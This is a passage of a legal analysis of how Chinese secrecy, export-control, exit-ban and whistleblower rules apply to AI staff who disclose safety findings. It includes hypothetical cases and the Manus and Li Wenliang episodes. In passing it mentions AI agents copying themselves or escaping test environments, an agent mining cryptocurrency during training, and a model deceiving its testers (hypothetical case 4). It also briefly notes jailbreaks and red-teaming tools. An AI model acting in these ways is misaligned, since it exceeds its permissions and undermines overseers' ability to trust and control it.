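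A transcript that helps someone grow a listed virus could be a controlled item, but its main danger is to public health. The commerce ministry would have to explain how the transcript also threatened an industry or a technology. A department might instead use the 2012 law, which refers to national security and interests generally and does not require a breach of any rule.

Article 4 partly fills a gap in the penalties for export violations. An engineer who gives a file away might escape the fines under both the Export Control Law and the catalogue, but the exit ban applies to any "Chinese citizen" who breaks the rules, even without a business or a profit. The engineer could still argue that the disclosure was not an export and so broke no rules.

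The ban could also help enforce the new duty to register exports of the technologies in the draft catalogue, since that duty has no announced penalty of its own. A founder who ignored the duty might have broken a rule on technology exports, which would satisfy the first part of the test. MOFCOM would still have to identify a possible danger to industrial or technological security.

The ground for conduct abroad is narrower in one respect, because the activity must actually endanger national security and interests, not merely be capable of it. The activity must also be unlawful. Suppose an engineer at a conference in Singapore gives a journalist unpublished evidence that a model can break into Chinese government systems. If the evidence is intelligence, the engineer may have committed a crime, and the authorities could impose an exit ban after the engineer returns, even before any trial. They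 could not properly use this ground to punish a lawful talk about published research. The ban has no practical effect on someone who stays abroad, because it runs from the date of return.

### Questions at the border

Article 3 of the order requires people applying to leave or enter China to give true and lawful reasons. Officials checking those reasons can ask for documents and electronic data, and the traveller must cooperate. Officials can stop anyone who makes a false statement from leaving.

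An engineer who claims to be going on holiday but plans to meet a foreign safety institute could therefore be stopped from travelling because of the lie, even if the meeting would be lawful. Officials checking the story on the engineer's phone might also find test transcripts. Article 3 ties the power to inspect to verifying a traveller's identity and stated reasons, so it does not authorise general searches for leaks, but a traveller may find that limit hard to enforce at an airport.

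Foreign staff at Chinese developers fall outside Article 4, which covers only Chinese citizens. Article 5 is about refusing visas and entry to blacklisted foreigners, although Human Rights Watch reads it as letting the authorities stop them from leaving. As CISTEC points out, Article 28 of the 2012 law prevents foreigners from leaving if they are criminal suspects or defendants, or if another law or administrative regulation bars their departure. A foreign engineer under investigation for an export offence could therefore be stopped from leaving China.

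### Notice and remedies

Under Article 6, the authority that imposes a ban must give the person written notice of the facts, reasons, legal basis and available remedies. It may withhold notice if telling the person could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters".

Song and Guan describe the notice as coming before a ban takes effect, but Article 6 does not require the notice to come first. Someone might not learn about a ban until passport control. Border officers must follow the deciding authority's instructions on what to tell the person, so they might not give a reason.

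The order does not create its own remedy, but general administrative law allows a person to request reconsideration (an internal review), normally within 60 days, or to sue within six months. If a State Council department imposed the ban, the same department conducts the review. A person who loses that review can go to court or ask the State Council for a final ruling. The ban normally stays in force during these proceedings.

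In court, the department has to prove that its decision was lawful. This should help an engineer whose disclosure contained no controlled technology, but it helps less if the engineer never received the reasons and so cannot tell which disclosure the department objected to. A court might also refuse to hear the case, because the Administrative Litigation Law excludes acts of state, such as those in defence and foreign affairs, from review. It is not certain that an export-related exit ban would count as an act of state.

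Zhou (2026) points out in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that exit bans for export violations have no fixed term, which makes delay more harmful. Article 4 does not require the department that imposed a ban to review it at regular intervals, so an engineer might have to persuade that department to lift it.

### Official assurances and deterrence

Shortly before the order took effect, the CAC tried to calm public concern by saying that the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activities and do not affect citizens with legitimate reasons to travel (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export*, 2026).

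Song and Guan support that assurance with a close reading of the text, arguing that the authorities may not stop someone from leaving solely because of the person's occupation or employer. This seems right for the export-control ground, which depends on what a person has done. A DeepSeek engineer who has transferred nothing should be as free to leave as an engineer in another industry.

The reported travel approvals make this less reassuring for leading AI staff. Officials reportedly choose people for that list because of their importance to the country, which comes largely from their work. A person's occupation may not justify an exit ban under Order No. 841, but it may still be why they must ask permission to travel. An official could also more easily base an exit ban on what a person knows under the older ground in the 2012 law, because that ground concerns what might happen if the person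 leaves.

Human Rights Watch expects the order to increase self-censorship among people who fear losing their freedom to travel. It also argues that the vague grounds breach international standards, which require any restriction on leaving a country to be necessary, proportionate and the least intrusive option. China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty containing the right to leave a country, so an engineer could hardly rely on it in a Chinese court.

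Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that the new travel rules give China a "wide remit" whose limits will become clear only through actual cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University said the restrictions "send a message" about leaks in sensitive areas.

Exit bans can deter staff even if few are imposed. An engineer who has relatives abroad or hopes for a job in London has a lot to lose from a ban with no end date. Even a small chance of one could discourage the engineer from sending a foreign institute a lawful one-sentence warning, because the authorities might suspect that technical files went with it.

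Employers may add their own restrictions. Song and Guan advise technology companies to review what staff will share before they travel, keep written records and set clear limits on what staff may discuss. They list AI researchers among those who need particular attention. These reviews and limits could protect an engineer from accidentally disclosing controlled technology at a conference, but they also let managers stop the engineer from discussing a safety problem the managers would rather hide.

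### Manus

The best-known recent exit ban in Chinese AI involved Manus, which makes AI agents, and came before Order No. 841. Manus moved its office from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Meta completed its purchase of the company that December, reportedly for about $2 billion. MOFCOM announced an assessment of the deal on 8 January 2026.

In March, the Financial Times reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, had summoned Manus co-founders Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, to Beijing. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) adds that the two lived in Singapore and that the Financial Times relied on three unnamed sources. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave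 China. They could still travel within the country, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*.

On 27 April, the commission announced that it was prohibiting the foreign investment and ordered the parties to undo the deal, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports that Meta had already integrated Manus's operations. Manus began operating independently again under its founders on 1 September, according to Key4biz's *Meta, la startup AI Manus torna indipendente dopo il blocco dell'acquisizione*. Press accounts of the separation do not mention whether the authorities had lifted the exit bans.

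The founders were selling a company and its technology to a foreign buyer, and nobody appears to have accused them of revealing a dangerous test result. The case is therefore poor evidence of how the authorities would treat an engineer who warned a foreign institute about a model.

The founders' case is better evidence of how an exit ban works in practice. Officials reportedly stopped the founders from leaving while the review was still under way, without arresting them or first announcing that they had broken a rule. According to Fortune, Beijing routinely does this to people who may face investigation. Moving the company and their homes to Singapore did not protect the founders once they returned to Beijing for a meeting. A former employee living abroad would have reason to get legal advice before accepting a similar invitation.

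The public does not know which legal provision the authorities used against the founders. CISTEC regards Order No. 841 as a clear legal basis for bans of this kind, but the founders were reportedly questioned about foreign investment. In a similar case today, MOFCOM could rely on Article 4 if it found a breach of the technology export rules, and would not have to set an end date for the ban.

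## Reporting a safety concern inside China and publishing with permission

China's rules on supplying intelligence abroad and exporting technology apply when information leaves the country or reaches a foreigner. An employee who reports an unclassified safety finding to a manager or a Chinese regulator therefore avoids most of the serious criminal risk. They could still lose their job, and Chinese law gives people who report dangerous AI models less protection than people who report mine hazards.

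### Telling the company

An employee can raise any concern with the company, including that a lawful release would be reckless. The company can delay a release even if no one has found a breach of the law. Under the 2026 trade secret rules, showing material to the company's managers is not disclosure.

Chinese law does not appear to require AI developers to run a channel for their own staff's safety concerns. The Interim Measures for generative AI require providers to accept complaints, but mainly from users. AI Safety in China describes an April 2025 report by Alibaba and a state standards institute that covers a system for reporting harmful content on platforms that use Alibaba's Qwen models. The system combines automated detection with human review and deals with the models' responses to customers.

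Large technology companies usually have integrity departments that investigate bribery and fraud. Because Alibaba is listed in New York, its audit committee must accept confidential complaints from employees about accounting. A tester worried about a model's capabilities with pathogens could write to either, but neither has a specific duty to act on such a complaint.

An ethics committee may be more useful. Since December 2023, national rules have required organisations whose AI research involves ethically sensitive areas to set one up, with some members from outside the organisation. The leader of an approved project must tell the committee if the ethical risks change, and the committee can suspend or end the project. It would have good reason to if an agent unexpectedly copied itself during a test. However, the committee may never hear about it if the project leader keeps quiet and the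 tester does not know whom to contact.

Under general labour law, an employer needs a legal ground to dismiss someone and must prove it if the employee disputes the dismissal. An employee who wins can seek reinstatement or take twice the normal severance pay. Transfers to another team and withheld discretionary bonuses are harder to challenge.

### Reporting to the CAC or the industry ministry

Under the Cybersecurity Law, anyone can report conduct that endangers network security to the CAC, the telecommunications authorities (chiefly the industry ministry) or the police. The Data Security Law gives people a similar right to report breaches of its rules. The authority must handle the report promptly, keep the reporter's identity confidential and protect their lawful rights. Neither law sets a deadline for a reply or expressly forbids employers from punishing the reporter.

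The Interim Measures give "users" a separate right to report a generative AI service that breaks the rules. An employee who uses the company's public chatbot could claim this right. But the measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to a model still in the laboratory. An employee would have a stronger case for reporting that the developer had falsified the security assessment for a public service.

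The CAC may now require more of developers than it did at the start of 2026. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that it has recently required behavioural controls, traceable models, safety tests and protection against loss of control. They do not name the rules. If these requirements bind developers, an employee whose company ignored signs of an agent escaping its test environment could report the company for breaking a rule. It is less clear whether the requirements would cover a model that obeys its operators but helps them grow a virus.

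If an AI system has caused damage, the CAC's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents may apply. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious incidents, usually within four hours, and the rules cover software faults as well as attacks. If a coding agent broke into a customer's system and caused direct losses of more than 5 million yuan, the developer would probably have to report the incident, and an employee who saw managers hide it could report the concealment. An agent that escaped its test environment without causing damage would probably not meet the threshold.

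An employee does not need to bring much proof, because the CAC can make a company that offers an AI service to the public explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. Its inspectors must keep any trade secrets confidential. A letter with the test's name, its date and the score that managers changed should be enough for the CAC to start asking questions. Attaching the full test file would strengthen the report, but the company's access logs might show who had copied it.

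The CAC's public hotline and website, 12377, mainly handle illegal and harmful online content. A written complaint to the officials who register AI models would be more likely to reach someone who understands a dangerous-capability test. If the finding contains a state secret, sending it through the website, by email or over an ordinary telephone line is itself a leak.

The industry ministry receives reports of software vulnerabilities, and its data rules provide for channels to report data security violations in the sectors it supervises. The ministry would be a natural place to report that a developer had sent a factory's protected control data abroad without the required assessment.

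China has no specialised central body for AI safety, according to Lee and Hedlin. The CAC and the industry ministry share oversight with the economic planning agency, the science ministry and others, so each could plausibly refer an employee with a safety concern to another.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, would not be much help either. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that it mainly represents China abroad and did not seem designed to test models itself. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University.

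Several of its member institutions do test models, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. Their staff could understand a technical warning but have no clear duty to act on one. The trade secret exception for whistleblowers also might not cover a disclosure to them.

### Reporting an export violation in confidence

An employee who thinks the company has exported a controlled item without a licence can report it under Article 31 of the Export Control Law. MOFCOM would normally handle the report, or the military authorities if it concerned a military product. In the National People's Congress translation, the article requires the authority to deal with reports promptly and "keep the informant confidential".

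Investigators can enter the company's premises, question its staff, and copy its contracts and correspondence. Article 29 requires the company to cooperate and the investigators to protect any trade secrets they learn. An employee can therefore tell them where the evidence is without taking any of it home.

Article 31 does not entitle the informant to a reward or a reply, and it does not forbid employers to dismiss them. If only five people knew about the transfer, managers might guess who had reported it. An employee who had helped send the file would be reporting their own possible offence. However, China's general law on administrative penalties allows lighter treatment for people who confess to something the authorities do not yet know about.

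Article 31 covers only violations of the Export Control Law. If a company exported a technology listed only in the technology export catalogue, the report would still go to MOFCOM, but the article's confidentiality protection might not apply. The article also does not cover danger alone. A report that a model gives usable help with a virus would concern the export authorities only if someone had unlawfully exported the model or related technical data, or was about to.

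### Complaining about officials

Sometimes the safety problem is a regulator's own conduct. Article 41 of China's Constitution gives citizens the right to criticise any state organ or official and to report unlawful acts or neglect of duty. An engineer could use this right to complain that a CAC official had accepted a security assessment while knowing the developer had falsified it.

The state organ concerned must establish the facts and deal with the complaint responsibly, and nobody may suppress it or retaliate. Complaints about officials often go to the Communist Party's discipline bodies and the state supervisory commissions, which work together. Under their 2020 rules, people who give their real names should learn within 15 working days whether the authorities have accepted the complaint, but anonymous complainants get no such reply.

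The Criminal Law partly protects this right. Under Article 254, an official who abuses their power to retaliate against a complainant can go to prison for up to two years, or up to seven in serious cases. It does not cover managers at private companies. Article 255 does, but it protects only accountants and statisticians who resist breaches of accounting or statistics law. A tester who refuses to change a model's safety score has no equivalent protection.

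Complainants must not invent or distort facts to frame somebody. The offence of false accusation does not cover honest mistakes, but an engineer would still be wise to separate what they saw from what they suspect. The Constitution is a weak basis for a lawsuit because Chinese courts do not use it as the legal ground for their judgments.

### Rewards and protection for insiders in other industries

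In 2018, a whistleblower helped expose that hundreds of thousands of children had received defective or expired vaccines. Caixin's *China Mulls Whistleblower System for Food and Drug Safety* (2019) describes the government's first plans for a whistleblower system, which came more than a year after the scandal. In September 2019, the State Council issued guiding opinions on market supervision. The opinions, published on gov.cn, called for systems for whistleblowers and internal informants, with generous rewards and strict protection for people who report serious violations or major hidden risks.

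The phrase "major hidden risks" could cover an AI test result even if the company had broken no rule. But guiding opinions direct government departments and give employees no enforceable rights. Departments then created separate schemes for their own fields.

The clearest ban on retaliation is in Article 54 of the Work Safety Law, which bars employers from dismissing employees or cutting their pay or benefits for criticising or reporting problems with the employer's safety work. National rules from 2018 also offer rewards of up to 300,000 yuan for confirmed reports to the authorities.

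Officials now want companies to pay for internal reports as well. In 2024, the State Council's work safety committee called for internal reporting and reward schemes in mining, chemicals, transport and other key industries by June 2025, and in all other industries by the end of 2025. Liu (2024) reports in Legal Daily that 7,529 companies in Liaoning province had already set up such schemes. In Yunnan, 2023 rules for province-owned companies use the term "whistleblower" for employees who report hazards or violations at their own workplace.

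These work safety rules apply to AI companies, since the law covers businesses generally and was amended in 2021 to mention emerging industries. Article 54 should protect an engineer who reported overheating batteries in a data centre. But the law is meant to prevent accidents during production, such as fires and explosions, so it would be hard to apply to a model that helps a distant user make a toxin. An employee might have a better argument if an AI system controlled machinery, such as a factory robot that failed to stop on command during a test.

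The other main schemes mostly offer rewards:

| Field | Scheme | Possible use by AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Market regulation | Up to 1 million yuan for reports of major violations, under rules in force since December 2021 | A developer sells a dangerous product or commits another major violation that the market regulator punishes |
| Drugs and medical devices | Rewards since June 2025 for employees and other insiders in research, manufacturing, sales or use | The AI system is a medical device, such as software that reads scans |
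| Securities and futures | A September 2025 draft would raise the minimum fine in a rewardable case from 100,000 to 1 million yuan | A listed developer seriously misleads investors about its safety tests |
| Environment | 2020 guidance encourages company insiders to report violations and sign their names | A data centre breaks pollution rules |

The market regulation scheme covers the most kinds of company. Xinhua's *China encourages whistleblowing to improve market regulation* (2019) reports that the regulator promised to encourage company insiders to report violations and to protect them better. DLA Piper's *China's whistleblowing regulations in the spotlight* (2022) says the reward rules strongly emphasise whistleblowers' rights, particularly in industries that are hard to monitor, such as food and medicine. The maximum reward of 1 million yuan, which DLA Piper's *Raising the Bar on Blowing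 the Whistle* (2022) put at about 157,000 US dollars, is large enough to matter to someone who might lose their job.

However, the authorities pay rewards only if they confirm a major violation of market rules. A tester could seek a reward for reporting that a company had broken product safety law by selling a dangerous AI-controlled appliance, but not for reporting that a chatbot was dangerous despite passing every required check.

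The drug and device scheme is narrower but better suited to insiders. LexisNexis' *Three Departments to Reward Internal Whistleblowers on Quality and Safety of Drugs* (2025) lists research and development organisations among those the scheme covers, so an engineer could use it before a diagnostic model reached hospitals. According to the securities regulator's explanation, its draft also provides for anonymous whistleblowers who supply the required further material. The environment ministry's 2020 guidance, also on gov.cn, bases rewards on confirmed environmental violations.

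Chai and Zhou (2022), writing in Shandong University's journal, argue that China's scattered reporting rules mostly suit people protecting their own interests. They recommend a separate law for public-interest whistleblowers, modelled partly on Japan's, with internal channels at large organisations, clearly named authorities to receive reports, and penalties for retaliation. Such a law might help AI staff, whose protection currently depends on whether a dangerous system falls under another industry's rules.

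### The proposed protection for AI whistleblowers

Article 70 of the scholars' model AI law would fill much of this gap. It covers potential major harms and security risks as well as breaches of the law, so an employee could report a dangerous test result even if no rule required the test.

The article would require developers, providers and users of AI to run effective internal reporting systems. Central government departments responsible for AI would also have to open dedicated channels for whistleblowers. Companies would be banned from retaliating and penalized if they did. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the protection was new in version 3.0 of the model law, published in March 2025. The newsletter compared it to proposals in California, which enacted whistleblower protections for some AI staff later that year.

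The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is an unofficial scholars' draft, according to an editor's note from DigiChina, the Stanford University project that published a translation. Version 3.0 is also unofficial, so an engineer who is dismissed cannot rely on it, though legislators may borrow from it.

China does not seem to have adopted a binding equivalent since. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger AI risk monitoring but does not specifically protect AI staff who report risks. The closest new provision is probably the whistleblower exception in the 2026 trade secret rules, which does not protect a whistleblower's job.

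### What happened to Li Wenliang

Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, is China's best-known example of someone getting into trouble for warning colleagues. On 30 December 2019, he told a private WeChat group of medical school classmates that his hospital had seven cases of SARS linked to a seafood market. He shared a test report and a lung scan, then added that doctors were still identifying the type of coronavirus. He asked the group not to pass the news on, but screenshots spread quickly.

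Hospital managers questioned him about where he had got the information. On 3 January, police made him sign a letter of reprimand for making untrue statements that had seriously disturbed public order. He later caught COVID-19 and died on 7 February 2020.

The hospital also reprimanded Ai Fen, the head of its emergency department, who had sent the test report to another doctor. She later told a Chinese magazine that managers had accused her of spreading rumours and told her not to discuss the disease even with her husband. Websites in China removed the interview soon after it appeared.

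After Li's death, the National Supervisory Commission, the state's top anti-corruption body, sent a team to investigate. On 19 March, it found that the police had wrongly issued the reprimand and had not followed proper procedure. It also noted that Li had passed on unverified information, some of it inaccurate, though he had meant to warn his classmates. Wuhan police withdrew the reprimand, apologised to his family and disciplined two officers. In April, the provincial government named him a martyr.

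The police could punish Li without a secrecy or export law because they treated his warning as a false rumour. They could do the same to an AI engineer who told a professional chat group that a released model was helping people make toxins. Early warnings are often partly wrong. Li called the virus SARS, but it was a new relative of it. An engineer might similarly mistake a fault in a test for a sign that a model is trying to escape.

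In January 2020, a commentary on the Supreme People's Court's social media account argued that police should tolerate inaccurate information if it is mostly true and the speaker means no harm. It suggested that the Wuhan public would have been safer if they had believed the rumour. An accused engineer could cite the commentary and the commission's findings, but neither binds the police.

Officials praised Li, but they did not begin to tolerate independent reporting in general. In December 2020, a Shanghai court sentenced Zhang Zhan, a former lawyer who had posted videos from Wuhan, to four years in prison for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". Zhang had publicly challenged the official account, whereas Li had warned people he knew. An engineer who posts a general attack on the government's AI policy would likewise take a greater risk than one who describes a single test to colleagues.

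Police reprimanded Li for a message to classmates, so his case is weaker evidence of what happens to people who report to regulators. But it shows that asking recipients to keep a warning private offers little protection, and that an official finding can come too late to help the person who gave the warning.

### Publishing with the employer's approval

An employee who publishes with permission can reach the public and foreign researchers without the risks of a leak. Once the company has agreed to make a test result public, it can hardly claim the result is still a trade secret, and a prosecutor would find it difficult to call it unpublished intelligence. The proposed technology export catalogue would exclude AI technology that is already in the public domain.

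State organs and units that handle state secrets must check material for secrets before publishing it. Universities and state laboratories commonly run such reviews, and many Chinese journals ask authors for a certificate from their institution confirming that a paper contains no state secrets. Private developers with no classified work appear to have no general duty under the secrecy law to review papers about their own commercial models, but most would want to check them anyway.

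A careful company would review the paper and its attachments separately. It might approve a table of scores, remove the test questions so that competitors could not train on them, and check the transcripts for controlled biological or chemical technology. Under the 2021 rules, it would also have to withhold details of any software vulnerability until a fix was available.

The company's approval makes it much harder to argue that an employee broke the law on purpose, but it does not bind prosecutors or regulators, who could still decide that the company had missed a secret. It also covers only the approved material. An engineer could present a published graph at a conference in Singapore, then answer a question about training methods and might reveal something the reviewers had never considered.

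The main drawback is that the people who approve the paper may be the ones who want to hide the result. They can delay publication until after the model's release, ask for a milder conclusion or refuse without giving a reason, and the author has no general right to appeal.

Several Chinese developers have nevertheless published unfavorable results. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, which Nature published in September 2025, included a safety evaluation. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate compared with leading models, and better when combined with an external system that filters risky exchanges. It also found that jailbreaks made harmful answers considerably more common. DeepSeek had released the model's weights in January, so outsiders could already test the model when the paper appeared.

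Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 evaluation and its 2026 update are closer to what a worried engineer might want to publish, since they cover self-replication, deception and biological misuse. But the laboratory is state-backed, and its public role includes studying such risks. Singer and colleagues also caution that the quality of evaluations by Chinese institutions, including this laboratory, is sometimes unclear.

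Alibaba's publications vary more in what they disclose. One of its teams reported that an agent had mined cryptocurrency during training, whereas the April 2025 report with the standards institute mainly describes safety practices. These include internal red-teaming, a platform called Moyu that simulates attacks on deployed models, and RedChain, a tool that generates attacks over several rounds of conversation. AI Safety in China found that the report focused on compliance with Chinese rules and did not discuss catastrophic risks.

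These examples show that developers can publish serious safety findings without the authorities visibly punishing anyone. We can learn little from them about results that managers refused to publish. An engineer is probably most likely to get approval for a paper that gives overall scores for a released model and describes a fix. A finding that should stop next month's launch is much harder to publish this way, because the review may not finish before the launch.

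If the model's weights are public, the engineer could suggest that the company invite a Chinese university to repeat the test. The university would need no secret files, and readers might trust its results more than the company's own. An engineer who approached the university alone would have to avoid revealing the unpublished result, since even a hint about which question to ask could draw on the employer's confidential work.

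### The China–US incident channel

In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that they also agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

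Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* names Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also lead the two countries' trade talks, as leaders of the China-US AI dialogue. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, the Chinese government said both sides had promised closer cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. 聯合新聞網 reported that the next dialogue was set for 27 November, but no detailed public account of its outcome seems to have appeared.

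The channel may not be ready to use. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal with serious events. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, gives the example of an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A failed test of an unreleased model might not meet either government's threshold, even if it gave the earliest warning of such an attack.

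An individual cannot use the channel, because it connects the two governments. A Chinese engineer who contacted an American official directly would still be giving information to a foreign government, with the risks that carries under the rules on intelligence and trade secrets. The announcements offer such a person no immunity. If American officials then asked Beijing about the incident, their question might lead Chinese investigators to look for the source.

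The engineer could report the incident to the CAC and hope that the Chinese government passed the warning on, but would probably never find out whether it did. Officials might prefer to say nothing if the incident embarrassed a leading Chinese company or revealed a weakness in government systems.

The channel could still help employees indirectly if China changed its rules to make it work. Triolo says both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Lee and Hedlin find that leading companies in both countries do not currently provide the information the channel would need. In an opinion piece for Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If China required companies to report dangerous test results at that stage, an employee whose company hid such results would then have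 a clear violation to report.

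## How the rules apply to six possible disclosures

An employee may be free to report a test result to the CAC but commit a crime by sending the same result abroad. The six hypothetical cases below simplify the facts to show how the laws interact. They are not legal advice.

### The order of questions

Each case takes the same questions in turn:

1. Is any of the information a state secret?
2. If not, is it a work secret or intelligence?
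3. Does it include trade secrets, protected data or an unpatched software flaw?
4. Does it contain technology that the Export Control Law or the technology export catalogue controls?
5. Who would receive it?
6. What could happen to the person who disclosed it?

The question about state secrets comes first because secrecy law restricts even a report to a regulator. Exporters also have to consider secrecy early because they are asked for a technology's secrecy grade on MOFCOM's new registration form, according to ChinaTalk. The question about the recipient comes fifth but often decides the case, and if the recipient is foreign, the second and third answers have to be checked again.

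A conclusion is "clear" if the text of the rules gives one answer, "arguable" if a lawyer could reasonably defend more than one, and "unknown" if it depends on facts or official practice that outsiders cannot see. Except in case 6, the employer is a private developer with no classified work.

### Hypothetical case 1: telling the CAC about a falsified assessment

An engineer discovers that managers replaced 300 failed answers in the security assessment of a public chatbot. The engineer writes to the CAC, giving the test's name, its date and the scores before and after the change.

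The scores are clearly not state secrets, because nobody has classified them. Clearly, the offence of supplying intelligence does not apply either, because it requires a recipient outside China, and the export rules do not apply because no technology leaves the country.

The scores may be trade secrets, but the 2026 exception for reports to state organs clearly covers the engineer's letter, because it exposes an illegal act to the authority that received the false figures. If the engineer had first copied the whole test file to a personal drive, the company could still argue that the copying was improper.

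The answer depends on the company's duty to give the CAC an honest assessment. If the managers had instead filed accurate figures but ignored a dangerous result from a test that no rule required, the engineer could still report it under the exception's public-interest ground, but the CAC might find no breach to punish. Sending a copy of the letter to a foreign newspaper would change the answer much more, because the exception would not cover that copy.

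The engineer's job is less secure than the legal position suggests. The engineer could challenge a dismissal, but no rule expressly protects AI staff from retaliation. It is unknown whether the CAC would investigate or whether the engineer would hear the result.

### Hypothetical case 2: an anonymous post about skipped tests

An employee posts under a pseudonym on a Chinese question-and-answer site that the company released a model without running the biological safety tests it had promised. The post names the tests but includes no test questions, results or code.

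The post clearly contains no state secret and no controlled technology. Foreign readers may see it, but the fact that a company skipped a test has little to do with national security, so a charge of supplying intelligence would be weak. That conclusion is open to dispute because the courts have not defined how far national "interests" extend.

The company might claim that its testing schedule is a trade secret, but it would have to explain why information about a test that never took place has commercial value. It might have a stronger claim under the confidentiality clause in the employee's contract. The employee cannot use the whistleblower exception, because it does not cover public posts. It is therefore arguable whether the post breaches the company's rights.

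The case depends mainly on whether the account is accurate. Police can treat a false post as a rumour, as they did with Li Wenliang's message, and the company can sue over damage to its reputation. Article 1025 of the Civil Code protects people who criticise others in the public interest, unless they invent or distort facts. An employee who saw the release checklist is in a stronger position than one who heard about it secondhand. Even an employee who saw it could be wrong, since the company could have paid an outside laboratory to run the tests.

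The authorities can identify the author despite the pseudonym. The Cybersecurity Law requires platforms to verify the identity of users who post, and platforms must cooperate with police investigations.

The whistleblower exception would cover sending the same account to the CAC. Adding the test questions would weaken the employee's position, because the questions are much more likely to be trade secrets. How long the post would stay online is unknown, since a platform can remove it without deciding whether it is true.

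### Hypothetical case 3: telling a foreign journalist about a dangerous result

A tester tells a reporter from a foreign newspaper, "Our unreleased model gave us usable help with growing a dangerous bacterium." The tester gives no prompts, answers or laboratory steps.

The result is clearly not a state secret, because no authorised person has classified it. The sentence also clearly transfers no controlled technology, because the reporter learns nothing about how to grow the bacterium or build the model.

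Lawyers could dispute whether the result is intelligence. A prosecutor could say that it is unpublished and concerns biological security, and that the tester gave it to a foreigner. The defence could answer that the warning describes a danger to everyone, and that Chinese institutions publish similar results about other models. Lawyers could also dispute whether the result is a trade secret, since the bare conclusion may have no commercial value. However, the offence of supplying trade secrets abroad requires no minimum loss.

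The outcome therefore depends on whether the result bears on China's national security or interests. If the model had instead broken into software used by Chinese ministries, a charge of supplying intelligence would be much stronger. If the company had already published the result, the tester would only be repeating public information, and both charges would mostly no longer apply. A report to the CAC would avoid the two offences that require a foreign recipient.

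A reporter would probably then ask how the model helped. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether "oral communications" could transfer controlled technology across borders. If the tester's answer included an unpublished correction to the laboratory protocol, it could require a licence under the dual-use rules.

The draft catalogue may make disclosing technical detail even riskier. MOFCOM says the draft would ban the export of certain technology for pathogenic microorganisms. For biomedical technology that is only restricted, the ministry promises automatic licensing when a public health emergency requires the export. Automatic licensing would not help the tester if the ban covered the protocol, and a warning about a future danger might not count as an emergency.

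The tester could lose their job and face a criminal investigation. It is unknown whether prosecutors would bring a case over a single sentence.

### Hypothetical case 4: sending a checkpoint and training code abroad

An employee finds that a model with 2.1 trillion parameters began to deceive its testers late in training. Managers refuse to investigate. The employee sends a foreign safety institute an unpublished checkpoint and the training code so that the institute can reproduce the failure, and asks for no payment.

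The files are clearly not state secrets, but they are almost certainly trade secrets, because they are valuable and unpublished and the company restricts access to them. Sending them abroad without permission fits the offence of supplying trade secrets to a foreign recipient, and a protective motive does not exempt the employee. The employee would therefore face a serious criminal risk even if no export rule applied.

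It is debatable whether the files are also intelligence. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security". A prosecutor could use the speech to present training code as a matter of national security. But the speech does not define what counts as a crime, and if every valuable trade secret were intelligence, the separate trade secret offence would have little purpose.

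The model is not on the dual-use list under the Export Control Law. The law's catch-all duty would be relevant if tests had shown that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but a tendency to deceive testers is weaker evidence of such a danger. It is therefore arguable whether the law requires a licence.

No entry in the current technology export catalogue clearly covers a general language model. Under the October draft, which is not yet in force, the checkpoint and code would be core technology because of the model's size.

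If the draft takes effect unchanged, the main dispute will be whether an unpaid leak is an export. Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规* concludes from dealings with officials that they mainly ask whether rights in a technology have moved from China to another country. A leak would not meet that test, since the company keeps all its rights.

However, according to the same article, a company probably exports technology when staff of its foreign affiliate consult finished technology held in China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal likewise say that a company can export technology while keeping the intellectual property, if a customer abroad gains the ability to use it, as the institute would here. If the employee also answered the institute's questions and helped to run the model, the arrangement would look much like technical cooperation, which the regulations cover. Whether this would be an export is arguable,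 but the argument that it is one becomes stronger each time the employee helps the institute.

Officials also have some freedom to choose which exports to pursue. According to the Mondaq article, they review technology exports case by case, and a company's market share, fame and influence on public opinion may affect the outcome. A leak from DeepSeek might therefore get more attention than the same leak from a small start-up.

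The employee has sent the technology itself without the owner's consent, and that decides the case. Sending only the checkpoint would not help much, because the checkpoint and the code are each valuable on their own. Sending instead a written description of when the deception began, with a graph of its frequency, would remove most of the export problem. The risks in case 3 would remain, however, and the institute could not confirm the result itself.

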